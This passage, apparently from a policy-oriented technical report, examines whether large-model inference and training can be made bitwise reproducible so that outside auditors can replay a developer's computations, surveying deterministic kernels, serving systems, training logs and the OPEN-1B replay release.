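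Rules on records are a good reply to the premises about cost and substitution, because the developer keeps its fast system and the auditor studies that same system. They don't answer the other two premises, because the auditor still needs computers and weights for the replay, and a more detailed log contains more that the developer would want to keep secret. So the weaker form of the argument against strict rules still holds, unless outsiders can do something useful with a small amount of computing or developers can protect the log.

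### What would decide each premise

To test the cost premise, a developer could serve a frontier model to real users with deterministic settings on and off, and compare the cost per token. For training, it could run the same comparison on identical chips and measure how much text each run processes in a day. If developers adopt deterministic settings without being required to, the premise is false for determinism, though the cost of full recording would have to be measured separately.

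To test the substitution premise, researchers would give the public system and the compliant one the same prompts, with many seeds, and count refusals, errors and rare dangerous replies. They would also need to compare the public system with itself on two different days. The premise holds only if the difference between the two systems is clearly larger than the difference between the public system's results on those two days.

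To test whether limited computing power would block outside study, somebody could plant a fault in the record of a large training run and ask a university group with a few machines to find it. The result would depend on how small a fault the group could detect and whether it needed the developer's weights or hardware.

Testing the secrecy premise requires two observations. Security researchers could try to extract weights or private messages from the part of a log that an auditor would see. To find out whether developers would admit fewer outsiders, analysts could compare how many external researchers have access, and how much they can examine, before and after a recording rule takes effect.

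## Must large-scale inference be unrepeatable?

Users who switch off random sampling still get different answers to the same prompt, and people often start from this observation when they argue that strict rules would make frontier inference too expensive to run. The variation has a much narrower cause than the spreading of a service over thousands of parallel processors, and engineers have several ways to remove it.

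### From server load to a different answer

Thinking Machines Lab rejects the usual explanation for unrepeatable inference, which is that parallel workers finish in an unpredictable order. According to the lab, the calculation that turns a prompt into scores usually contains no atomic additions, which add numbers in whatever order the workers finish. Programmers rarely need them there. If a chip with 100 cores has 500 sums to do, each core can do whole sums by itself. If there are too few sums to occupy every core, the cores can split each sum and combine the parts in a fixed tree order.

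The server as a whole is therefore deterministic, but a busy one almost never gets the same set of requests twice. Heavier traffic puts more requests in each batch, the batch size determines the shape of the matrices, and the software picks a kernel for that shape. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers. With many requests in the batch, each core has enough work of its own, so it adds one request's numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. With a single request, some cores would sit idle, so two of them share the sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). The two results can differ in their last digits.

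Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab showed this by multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the top row of a batch of 2,048. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The example was deliberately extreme, since each result was the sum of 4,096 products of up to a million each. Processors other than GPUs have the same problem, because it comes from the varying load.

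To see the effect on whole answers, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters. Sampling was off and each reply was 1,000 tokens long. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

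Changes in load affect wording far more often than correctness. *Detent* reports a test in which Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model run on the SGLang serving program, answered 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent.

### Kernels that ignore the batch

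The direct remedy is to write kernels that add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. On a single chip, only three operations in an ordinary language model need this change: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Thinking Machines Lab fixed all three.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, which requires the sum of their squares. If a single core handles each token, a bigger batch gives each core more tokens, but the order within each sum stays the same. A small batch leaves some cores idle. A fast kernel would then split each sum across them, but a batch-invariant kernel can leave them idle, since a small batch doesn't take long anyway.

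Matrix multiplication is harder, because fast libraries adapt to the shape of the matrices. They divide the output into tiles and change the tile size. They may also split long sums between cores, or switch to a different hardware instruction that adds in its own internal order. The lab instead used one configuration for every shape.

In attention, each new token draws on stored results from all the earlier tokens in its conversation, so the sums get longer as the conversation does. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and has 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones. It needs five blocks if it handles the two sets separately, three for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, but only four if it handles all 128 together, so the additions are grouped differently. The lab's version therefore stores the new tokens first and then handles them all together.

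Long conversations also have to be split across several cores, and an ordinary kernel sets the number of parts according to how busy the chip is. It might divide 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 under one load and two parts of 500 under another. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead of their number, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

A server can also keep more than one kernel for the same operation, provided that they all add in the same order. Qin and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4 uses two attention kernels for generating text. Both add in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing any bits of the result. This works because a fixed tree of partial sums gives the same bits however many cores compute it.

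*DeepSeek-V4* claims bitwise reproducibility across training and inference for a family of models. The largest has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, DeepSeek describes the overhead as minimal for its kernels in general and negligible for generating text. This is DeepSeek's own assessment, but DeepSeek also had to serve the model.

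SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, now offer optional modes built on batch-invariant kernels. Qin and colleagues tested these modes with two attention kernels in each program and found that the modes don't always work. They changed the batch, cut prompts into chunks of different sizes, reused stored results from earlier requests, and compared tokens the model had generated with the same tokens supplied as part of a prompt. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four combinations of program and kernel passed every comparison. With Google's Gemma3-4B, all four failed in every category. One cause was an attention kernel that used the longest conversation in the batch to decide whether to apply the model's limited attention window, so one user's long conversation could change the rounding for everyone else in the batch.

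Their own engine, Vosti, fixes every choice of kernel in advance. It passed all 784 comparisons on each of seven models, and a machine-checked proof covers the design, assuming the compiler and the GPU behave as expected. Vosti is slower than the ordinary modes of both programs. The failures matter more to an auditor than the new engine does, because they show that a setting labelled "deterministic" is not enough evidence that a service is deterministic. Somebody has to test it with the particular model and kernels in use.

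### Keeping the fast kernels

Other engineers have tried to keep the ordinary kernels and control their inputs. Most of these kernels are position-invariant, meaning that a request gets the same result in any slot of the batch as long as the batch size stays fixed.

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates tokens in a fast run and treats them as provisional until they have been checked, so users receive only checked tokens. After a few dozen tokens, the server runs them through the model again in a pass of fixed size, which always gives the same result, and compares the two versions. If the fast run produced "born in New York City" and the check gives "born in Queens", the server keeps "born in", takes "Queens" from the check, discards the remaining provisional tokens and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the check, because a rounding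 difference left in them could affect later tokens.

With LLM-42, only requests that need determinism bear the overhead. In SGLang's deterministic mode, one such request slows down all the others in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together, one of which needed determinism. Total output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode, and to 911 with LLM-42.

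The method works less well when every request needs determinism. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 discarded 18 percent of its provisional tokens with Qwen3-8B and 45 percent with the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They suggest that a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, after which the two runs do quite different calculations. When all traffic was deterministic, LLM-42 was slower in their test than batch-invariant kernels.

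Their system, CoRun, uses fixed batch sizes. It processes each prompt alone, then generates text in batches of exactly 256, filling empty slots with dummy entries. It ties the random number generator to the request instead of the slot, so sampled replies are repeatable too. A few operations, including one way of adding results across chips, are not position-invariant, so CoRun replaces them with fixed-order versions. On three large models, its throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

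Padding wastes computation when traffic is light. With only one active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the padded batch exceeded 64. It therefore suits a large evaluation job better than a chat service with few users online. Zhao and colleagues also tested its repeatability on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens of output each, so the claim that it is repeatable depends mainly on their proof and on the kernels having the property the proof assumes.

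*Detent* addresses a gap in the batch-invariant approach. Even if each kernel ignores the batch, the software may choose a kernel based on the batch, and two batch-invariant kernels can round differently. The built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang avoid this by allowing only one conservative kernel per operation. Detent keeps the faster batch-invariant kernels and traces how information about the batch affects the choice between them. It then replaces the smallest possible set of values with constants so that the choice no longer depends on the batch. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, fixing three of the 8,076 values in the selection logic is enough.

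Before deployment, Detent tunes these constants to the expected traffic. In one test with Qwen3-30B-A3B, processing long documents took more than four times as long with constants tuned for short chats as with constants tuned for long documents. An operator could retune when traffic changes, but new constants can change the results, so an auditor would need to know which constants were in use when the results were produced.

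### What the overhead figures measure

Secondary accounts give the slowdown from Thinking Machines Lab's fix as about 20, 34 or 61 percent. The lab's post contains the data for the 20 and 61 percent figures, which measure different things. The new matrix multiplication kernel performed 20 percent worse than NVIDIA's standard library. A complete job of 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B took 61 percent longer (42 seconds instead of 26), which means 38 percent less throughput. The engineers had not put much effort into speed, and a version with a less efficient attention kernel took 55 seconds.

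*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* cites the 20 percent as a loss of throughput, but the original post does not support that interpretation. The 34 percent does not appear in the post. It is within the 24 to 36 percent range that Gond and colleagues measured for SGLang's deterministic mode, so it may come from a test of that later software.

Even for a single kernel, the performance loss depends on the matrix and the chip. When Gond and colleagues tested the lab's multiplication kernel on a matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B, it peaked at 194 trillion operations a second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard library, a loss of 63 percent instead of 20 percent.

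| Method | Model | Hardware | Cost compared with the ordinary engine | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | Qwen3-8B | One GPU, type not stated | 61% more time for the whole job | Thinking Machines Lab |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Llama-3.1-8B | H100 PCIe | 24–36% less throughput | Gond and colleagues |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3, Hy3 | Not stated | Up to 74% less throughput | Zhao and colleagues |
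| Deterministic modes of both programs | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Four H100s | 1.67–10.3 times as long per output token | *Detent* |
| LLM-42, with one request in eleven deterministic | Llama-3.1-8B | H100 PCIe | 2% less throughput | Gond and colleagues |
| CoRun | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Not stated | 17% lower peak speed when generating text, plus longer waits while it reads prompts | Zhao and colleagues |
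| Detent, tuned for each load | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Four H100s | 1.04–1.17 times as long per output token | *Detent* |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests used different loads, software versions and measures. The two rows from *Detent* are the most useful to compare because they test methods on the same models, chips and workloads. They suggest that most of the overhead of the built-in modes comes from cautious engineering and that determinism itself adds fairly little. However, Detent's developers ran that comparison themselves, and its largest model had 70 billion parameters.

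### Identical bits from unmodified engines

All these methods change how the server works. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a June 2026 study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines whether an auditor could instead exactly repeat an ordinary server's work. Its author, Naci Cankaya, ran vLLM and another standard program, Hugging Face Transformers, on rented NVIDIA chips without turning on any deterministic settings.

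Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared the models' output scores and, where the software exposed them, some of the internal numbers. To compare text generation under different conditions, Cankaya fed the same tokens into each run so that one changed word could not make the runs diverge. When the hardware type, software, number format, parallel layout and batch size were fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit for models from several developers, including mixture-of-experts models with contexts of around 120,000 tokens.

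The exceptions were some models with compressed weights. Developers often store weights as small integers to save memory, and a kernel has to convert them back during the calculation. With Qwen3-8B in one compressed format, repeated runs agreed when vLLM used one such kernel but disagreed when it used another, whose source code contained atomic additions. Repeated runs of Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model with 4-bit integer weights, also disagreed, and Cankaya traced this to the same conversion step. In these cases, the obstacle was specific software that operators can sometimes replace.

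Identical results don't require the same physical chip. Chips of the same model from two cloud companies gave identical results, and so did the H200 and two versions of the H100. Results differed between the A100, A40, L40S and H100. The effects of software updates were less predictable. One update to NVIDIA's software changed nothing on an A100, while switching between two older versions shifted internal values by 1 to 5 percent.

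An auditor may not own the chip that ran the computation, so Cankaya wrote an emulator that reproduces a GPU's rounding on ordinary processors. The matrix units in an NVIDIA chip add several products at once. They line the products up with the largest one, cut off any digits outside a fixed window, and add what remains as integers. An A100 adds eight products and the running total together in each step. The emulator follows the same procedure, using each chip's window size and number of products per step.

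For functions such as exponentials, the chips use built-in tables whose results differ slightly from the usual rounding standard. Cankaya ran every possible input through the chip and saved the outputs, which took up four gigabytes for the exponential alone. The emulator also has to add numbers in the same order as each kernel. A catalogue records which kernel NVIDIA's library uses for each matrix shape.

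Cankaya tested the emulator on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. It reproduced the feed-forward block, one of the two main parts of a layer, bit for bit on four types of GPU. It did the same for the other part, attention, across 71 million intermediate values. A pass through all 36 layers also matched on an A100, for prompts of 32 and 250 tokens. The emulator failed on the H100 with a 100-token prompt, where NVIDIA's library used a proprietary kernel that Cankaya had not modelled. In one matrix multiplication, 38 percent of the values were wrong.

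Without the emulator, an auditor who repeats A100 work on an H100 learns much less. In Cankaya's tests, a false batch size changed the scores about as much as the change of chip did, so the auditor could not have detected the false batch size.

The study's emulator handles only dense models, which use every parameter for every token, whereas most frontier models are mixtures of experts. Cankaya argues from the code of one such model that supporting them would require no new kind of arithmetic, but did not build that support. The repeated runs included larger models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.6, but none took place on a service with real users. The study used only NVIDIA hardware.

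Cankaya's proposed log, in which little but the batch size changes from pass to pass, may also record too little for a busy server. In Qin and colleagues' tests of ordinary vLLM with Llama-3.1-8B, only 3 of 14 comparisons matched when the server reused stored results, and 49 of 90 matched when it split prompts differently. An auditor would therefore also need a record of when the server reused results and how it split prompts. This would add a few numbers per request, which is still tiny compared with the calculation itself.

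Some 8-bit number formats are a harder case. *Detent* points out that when software picks one scale for all the numbers in a batch, the scale depends on every request in that batch. Cankaya never saw the content of neighbouring requests affect a result, but with such a format it could. The operator would have to log the scale as well, or give each token its own scale.

### What remains of the cost premise

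The evidence suggests that large-scale inference can be repeatable. DeepSeek chose to use deterministic kernels for a model that it estimates is three to six months behind the frontier. An operator that prefers not to change its inference engine can keep a log and let auditors carefully repeat the computation.

Developers also have a commercial reason to want repeatable inference. In reinforcement learning, an inference engine generates attempts at a task, and a training program recalculates their probabilities before adjusting the weights. Training can go wrong if the two programs round differently. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, a run with mismatched rounding collapsed partway through. Making the two programs' results identical to the bit prevented the collapse, as did a statistical correction. *Detent* reports a similar collapse with an ordinary engine and none when the engine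 matched the training program.

Opponents can still say that nobody has published how much deterministic serving would slow a leading closed model, with its own chips, number formats and unpredictable traffic. A developer that had to switch on an off-the-shelf deterministic mode at short notice could face the tenfold slowdown in the table. A sensible rule would allow time for better engineering or accept logs instead. A rule that required identical bits from every type of chip would be much harder to meet, since none of the serving methods in the table provides that.

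These objections apply to particular ways of writing the rule. They don't justify a developer in withholding its real model from auditors on the grounds that repeatable inference costs too much. Opponents who still want to argue from cost have to show that the problem lies in training.

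## Can a training run on thousands of chips be replayed?

A rounding difference in a chatbot's reply matters only until the conversation ends, but every training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so one changed bit affects all the later steps. A large run also lasts weeks on thousands of chips, some of which fail along the way. Even so, Google, DeepSeek and the Chinese company Meituan have all built deterministic training systems for large models, for their own engineering reasons. Exact replay is harder when machines train without waiting for each other, because the result then depends on their timing, which someone has to record.

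### Where a run loses its order

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which works back through the layers to compute the gradient. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, most of the nondeterminism arises in the backward pass. In the forward pass of attention, a token collects information from earlier tokens, and one core can do the whole sum. In the backward pass, a token's gradient sums contributions from every later token it influenced, which may be 5,000 for a token near the start of a document. Different cores handle different later tokens, so they add to the same total in whatever order they finish, often with atomic additions.

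Mixture-of-experts models have a further problem, because chips constantly send tokens to each other's experts and gradients back. If several chips write into one shared buffer on the receiving chip, each takes the next free space, so the order of the entries depends on network timing. The receiving chip then adds them up in that order.

Machines that hold copies of the model also have to add up their gradients. They can pass a running total around a ring, or add in pairs and then combine the pairs, and the two methods round differently. Either method gives repeatable results as long as the same machines keep the same positions. But if one of eight machines drops out, the software has to regroup the sum, and the training step may also lose the text that machine was processing.

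A restarted run needs the same text in the same order as before. Data loaders often read several files at once and shuffle whatever they have in memory, so a run resumed from a checkpoint that contains the weights but not the loader's state may get different text. A simple remedy is to compute each batch from the seed and step number alone, so that step 40,000 always gets the same documents. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a system in which data flow, computation and communication are all deterministic.

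When a chip stops working during training, engineers remove it and resume from a saved state. But a chip can also miscalculate without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption, and the wrong number then goes into the weights. If nobody notices, a later replay on healthy chips will produce the right number and fail to match the record, which could make an honest developer look dishonest.

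Finally, some training methods are asynchronous, meaning that machines run without waiting for one another. A machine that is half a second late may then miss an update, which changes the weights far more than rounding does.

### Replaying steps to find faulty chips

Google used exact replay in training before most of the current debate about auditing. *Gemini* (2023), the report on the first models of that name, describes "fully deterministic infrastructure". Google trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, on its own accelerator chips (TPUs), in pods of 4,096 spread over several data centres. At that scale, the engineers expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. They repeated suspect calculations to find the faulty chip, since two healthy chips of the same type should give the same bits. They also say determinism helped them quickly find the causes of other failures while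 developing Ultra.

To recover from breakdowns, Google kept several copies of the model's state in memory instead of relying on periodic checkpoints in storage. Recovery was much faster than for its earlier models PaLM and PaLM 2, and the share of time spent on useful new steps rose from 85 to 97 percent for the largest job. Copies in memory are temporary, however, so an auditor can start a replay from one a year later only if the developer also saved it to permanent storage.

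By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), replay was an automatic part of training. The run used several pods of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres. When a step produces suspicious measurements, the system immediately repeats it and compares checksums (short codes computed from the data) of each chip's intermediate results. It usually identifies the faulty chip within a few minutes, whereas finding a machine that was corrupting data could take many hours in earlier runs.

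The system replayed about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those replays revealed hardware corruption, or about one in 6,700 of all steps. In the other cases, the unusual measurements presumably came from the data or the model.

Engineers can repeat individual steps of a very large training run soon afterwards on the same cluster, as Google did with Gemini 2.5. About 4.5 percent of the steps computed in that run were replays or rollbacks used for debugging. Hardware failures also interrupted the run several times an hour, and after each one the system continued with fewer chips until the missing group recovered. Repeating the whole run later would therefore require a complete log of which chips took part in each step, how the text was divided among them, and which steps the engineers discarded.

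Meituan makes a broader claim about repeatability in *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). It trained the model on tens of thousands of accelerators within 30 days and made every computation and communication operation deterministic. When its engineers repeated any step, they got exactly the same loss, the number that measures the model's prediction error. This is good evidence of repeatability, but matching weights would be stronger evidence, because the loss is a single number for a whole batch and two slightly different sets of weights can produce the same rounded value. An auditor would also want hashes of the weights.

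Developers also use exact repetition to test new software. If a faster kernel is supposed to do the same additions in the same order, any change in the loss means there is a mistake. *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* describes several optimisations designed to keep the loss bit-for-bit identical whether they are on or off. It also describes aligning the order of addition in two methods of exchanging tokens between experts, so that developers could check one against the other. Without such checks, a small bug could go unnoticed among rounding differences for weeks and force the company to repeat an expensive run.

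### DeepSeek's deterministic backward pass

*DeepSeek-V4* gives the most detailed public account of how to make a large model's backward pass deterministic. The 1.6-trillion-parameter version was trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, so training took at least about 350,000 steps. DeepSeek changed three parts of the backward pass.

In attention, each group of cores on a chip now writes its gradients to its own buffer. When all the groups have finished, another operation adds the buffers in a fixed order, so the result doesn't depend on which group finished first, as in the two-worker sum earlier.

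In the mixture-of-experts layers, each chip puts its tokens in a fixed order before sending anything, and the receiving chip keeps a separate area for each sender. Suppose chip A sends two gradients and chip B sends three. In a shared buffer, the five could arrive in many different orders. With separate areas, each gradient always goes in the same place, so the receiving chip can add all five in the same order every time.

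The remaining change is to a small matrix multiplication with only 24 outputs per token. With so few outputs, DeepSeek still has to split each sum among several cores to keep them busy, but each core stores its partial result separately, and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order.

DeepSeek says it wanted determinism to debug hardware and software and to investigate loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error. Researchers can return to a checkpoint before a spike and study it as it recurs, but replay alone doesn't get the run past the spike, because the same weights and data will produce it again.

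The run had spikes, and rolling back alone did not stop them from recurring. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, though it doesn't say whether exact replay led to this finding. One remedy was to choose each token's experts using slightly older weights. This made steps take about 20 percent longer, so the system did it only after a spike, when it rolled back a short distance, trained this way for a while, and then returned to normal. An outsider's replay would have to make the same switches at the same steps. It would do so automatically if the trigger depended only on the loss, but logging each switch would remove any doubt.

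### Random rounding in a repeatable run

The same training system uses stochastic rounding, which appears to conflict with determinism. DeepSeek stochastically rounds the gradients of the experts' weights to a 16-bit format to halve the amount of data that chips exchange. Ordinary rounding would turn 2.3 into 2 every time, and these errors could accumulate over many steps. Stochastic rounding turns 2.3 into 2 with 70 percent probability and into 3 with 30 percent probability, so the average stays at 2.3.

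A pseudorandom generator with a recorded state can reproduce the random numbers used for rounding, as it can for sampling tokens, but it is harder to ensure that each gradient gets the same number again. If each chip simply takes the next number from its own stream, dividing the work among chips differently will change which number each gradient gets. A safer design computes each random number from the seed, the step number and the gradient's position in the model, so that it doesn't matter which chip does the rounding.

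*DeepSeek-V4* describes the rounding but not how the system seeds it, so an outsider could not reproduce these gradients from the published description. The paper's claim of reproducible training is still plausible.

After rounding the gradients, the chips exchange them, and each chip uses a 32-bit format to add the pieces it receives. DeepSeek says it does this for accuracy, because passing a low-precision running total from chip to chip would add a new rounding error each time. This method also makes it easier to add the pieces in a fixed order, because each chip has all of them before it starts adding.

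### What deterministic training costs

*DASH* (2026), a paper on scheduling attention calculations, reports a much higher overhead than DeepSeek does. In a widely used family of attention kernels, deterministic mode can reduce the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9 percent. Much of the loss occurs because the cores have to add to a shared total in a fixed order, so a core that finishes early has to wait for the cores ahead of it.

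DASH reduces the waiting by changing the order in which cores do their tasks. It represents the backward pass as a graph of tasks, some of which can't start until others finish. The whole calculation takes at least as long as the longest chain of dependent tasks, so DASH looks for schedules that shorten this chain. Its two schedules make the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast.

The 37.9 percent loss applies to one operation, so the effect on a whole training step is smaller. If the backward pass of attention takes 15 percent of a step, a 37.9 percent loss of throughput makes it take 1.61 times as long, which lengthens the whole step by about 9 percent. For very long documents, attention takes more of the step, so the penalty would be higher.

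DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its kernels in general and says that its matrix multiplications match or beat the standard method of splitting sums in most major cases. These are the developer's own claims about individual kernels, not a comparison of two complete runs with determinism on and off. DeepSeek also wrote many of its kernels specifically for this model, so a company with older software might lose more speed at first.

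Still, the evidence strongly suggests that frontier training can be deterministic at a usable cost. Google and Meituan chose to keep determinism on while training with thousands of chips, where a slowdown of even a few percent is expensive. Donaghy and colleagues gave up some training for OPEN-1B to meet a stricter requirement, identical bits on different types of hardware, which none of the developers of these larger runs claim to have met.

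### When machines don't wait for each other

In ordinary data-parallel training, every machine has to finish its part of a step before any can begin the next. One slow or broken machine can therefore hold up thousands of others. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a method that removes this dependence, and with it the fixed order that makes ordinary training easy to repeat. It divides the cluster into several "learners", each a group of chips with its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. The run proceeds as follows:

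1. Each learner trains on its own text without waiting for the others. After every step, it reports to a central program, the "syncer", how many steps and tokens it has completed.
2. The syncer divides the model into 24 fragments and updates one of them at each step, so each fragment's turn comes every 24 steps. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners (a quorum) have reported. In most of the experiments, one was enough. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that slower learners can take part.
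3. The syncer fetches the fragment from the learners that reported, combines their changes and updates its own master copy.
4. It sends the new version of the fragment to the learners, which have carried on training in the meantime. Each learner replaces its own version when the new one arrives.

Timing affects the result by determining which learners contribute to an update and how many steps each learner completes before it receives the new fragment.

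The syncer gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. The weight is the number of tokens since the last update multiplied by the average number of tokens per step. Suppose that in 24 steps learner A has processed 24 million tokens and learner B, which has lost half its chips, has processed 12 million. Counting in millions, A's weight is 24 × 1 = 24 and B's is 12 × 0.5 = 6, so A has 80 percent of the influence on the update and B has 20 percent. If B reports too late, A alone determines the update. A run in which B reports in time and a run in which it doesn't produce models that differ by much more than rounding error, although both runs follow the method correctly.

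To make such a run repeatable, the syncer records an event tape. The tape contains every failure and recovery, the learners' token counts, and a "vector clock" for each machine at each step. A vector clock lists the latest step that the machine has on record for every other machine, which lets the software work out which machines had received what, and when. During a replay, the syncer follows the tape instead of the actual arrival times. It waits for the learners listed on the tape, gives them the recorded weights, and has each learner apply the update at the same local step as before. According to the Google team, the replay then produces identical bits regardless of the hardware conditions at the time.

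The tape is small because it contains a few counters per machine, not the model. It doesn't record the order of additions inside a learner, so the kernels there still need to be deterministic. One of Google's experiments mixed two generations of chips in the same run, and replaying such a run exactly would probably require each learner to use the same generation of chip as it did originally.

Replay also loses the method's main advantage, which is that the other learners can carry on when one fails. If the tape records a contribution from a learner whose chips fail during the replay, the others have to wait for it or go back to a checkpoint. Saving a checkpoint takes care too, because the machines are at different steps and their saved states have to be consistent with each other. The syncer saves its state and sends out a marker, each learner saves its state when the marker arrives, and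 the syncer stores any messages that were still in transit.

Google tested the method on models much smaller than the largest in use. Most had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the largest was a 12-billion-parameter model trained by eight learners in different parts of the United States. The experiments used around a thousand real chips. To simulate larger clusters, the researchers wrote tapes of invented failures and had the real system follow them. One test simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, which means a failure about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that drops failed groups of chips. The two methods produced 5-billion-parameter models with almost the same average score on text tests, 69.8 and 69.7.

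The synthetic tapes show that the system can follow a prescribed sequence of events. The researchers say the design guarantees bitwise identity, but the results they report for these experiments, test scores and lost time, don't test it directly. A stronger demonstration would record a real run with real failures, replay it on another cluster and publish the hashes of both sets of weights.

### Reinforcement learning

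In reinforcement learning, which usually follows the main training on text, the model learns from rollouts, which are its own scored attempts at a task. A small difference in one rollout can therefore change the text the model learns from in the next step.

The inference engine and the trainer often calculate different probabilities for the same rollout, partly because the engine generates it one token at a time, while the trainer processes the finished text all at once. *Detent* gives the example of a 100-token prompt and a 50-token reply. The engine processes the prompt's 100 tokens together and then the reply's 50 one at a time, but the trainer processes all 150 together, so the two group their sums differently. They may also use different kernels and number formats.

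The trainer needs the probability that the model gave each token when generating it. If the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.5000 and the trainer calculates 0.4995, the ratio is 0.999. If the same error occurred in the same direction on all 1,000 tokens of a rollout, the trainer's probability for the whole rollout would be only 37 percent of the inference engine's. In practice, the errors partly cancel out, but they can still push training in a wrong direction.

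Two deterministic programs can still round differently, so making each one deterministic doesn't solve this. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, *Detent* compared the two programs' token probabilities at each of 100 training steps. With ordinary software, 1 to 48 percent of tokens matched to the bit. With SGLang's deterministic mode and a trainer that used batch-invariant operations, the share was 10 to 64 percent. When both programs used the same kernels and the same fixed settings, every token matched at every step. This setup took about 3 percent longer to generate each token than the ordinary engine.

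The collapse mentioned earlier came from a separate test by the same team, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a training recipe already known to be unstable. With the ordinary engine, the model's success rate on a mathematics competition fell from 29.2 to 8.5 percent between steps 299 and 500. Training with matching engines took 18 percent longer per token. This test shows that numerical mismatch can ruin a run, but not how often that happens in frontier training runs.

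Matching engines also make rollouts repeatable. *Detent* reports that, for each of three models with up to 70 billion parameters, all 512 sampled solutions to school mathematics problems were identical when the engine regenerated them alongside different requests. The slowdown was larger here, with throughput 8 to 16 percent below that of the ordinary engine.

Many developers also let generation run asynchronously, because some rollouts take much longer than others and the trainer would otherwise sit idle. The inference engine then continues with older weights while the trainer moves on, and one long rollout may even contain tokens from several versions of the model. Bit-identical engines remove the rounding differences between the two programs, but they can't remove the difference between old weights and new ones. As with Decoupled DiLoCo, the outcome depends on timing, so a replay needs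 a record of it. The log would have to include:

- the version of the weights that produced each token, and the point at which the engine switched versions
- the seed and sampling settings of each rollout
- the order in which finished rollouts entered the training batches, along with any that the system discarded as too old
- the score of each rollout, or the exact version of whatever produced the score
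- every interruption, and how the system recovered from it

DeepSeek's cluster can stop a rollout at any moment to make room for more urgent work. If the system restarted interrupted rollouts from the beginning, short answers would be more likely to finish than long ones. For example, with one interruption per 10,000 tokens on average, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 90 percent chance of finishing undisturbed, but one of 10,000 tokens has only a 37 percent chance. The model would gradually learn to write shorter answers just because of the interruptions.

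DeepSeek therefore logs each token as soon as the model generates it and continues from the log after an interruption. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that a deterministic engine could avoid the bias by regenerating the same answer from the same seed, but this would waste computation. After a serious hardware failure, the system rebuilds its stored intermediate results by processing the logged tokens all at once. On an ordinary engine, the rebuilt results could round differently from the originals, so an auditor would need to know where the interruption occurred.

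A token log lets an auditor check the training and the rollouts separately. To check whether the trainer turned the recorded rollouts into the published weights, the auditor can feed the logged tokens and scores to the trainer without generating anything. To check whether the model wrote those rollouts, the auditor has to run the inference engine with the right version of the weights, so the developer needs to keep those versions too.

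When the model uses tools, their responses also become part of the training data. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of isolated computer environments at once for tool use and records every command and its result in order. If an interrupted task resumes, the system returns the recorded results for commands that have already run. This saves time and prevents errors from commands that are unsafe to run twice, such as one that adds a line to a file. With these records, a replay can also use an outside program's original response even if that program would now give a different one.

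## What an outsider with few computers can check

Exact repetition is most likely to be useful to an outsider without the developer's computers when the outsider repeats only small parts of a training run. In September 2026 the start-up Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a language model it had trained specifically so that outsiders could do this.

### Replaying one step of OPEN-1B

Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, over 29.5 days on 48 H100 GPUs in six servers. They released the model with its training data, a checkpoint from every hundredth step, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps, and a program that repeats a step on a single machine. The program runs on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and on ordinary CPUs. If the developers trained the model as they say, an auditor's hash for a step will match the published one.

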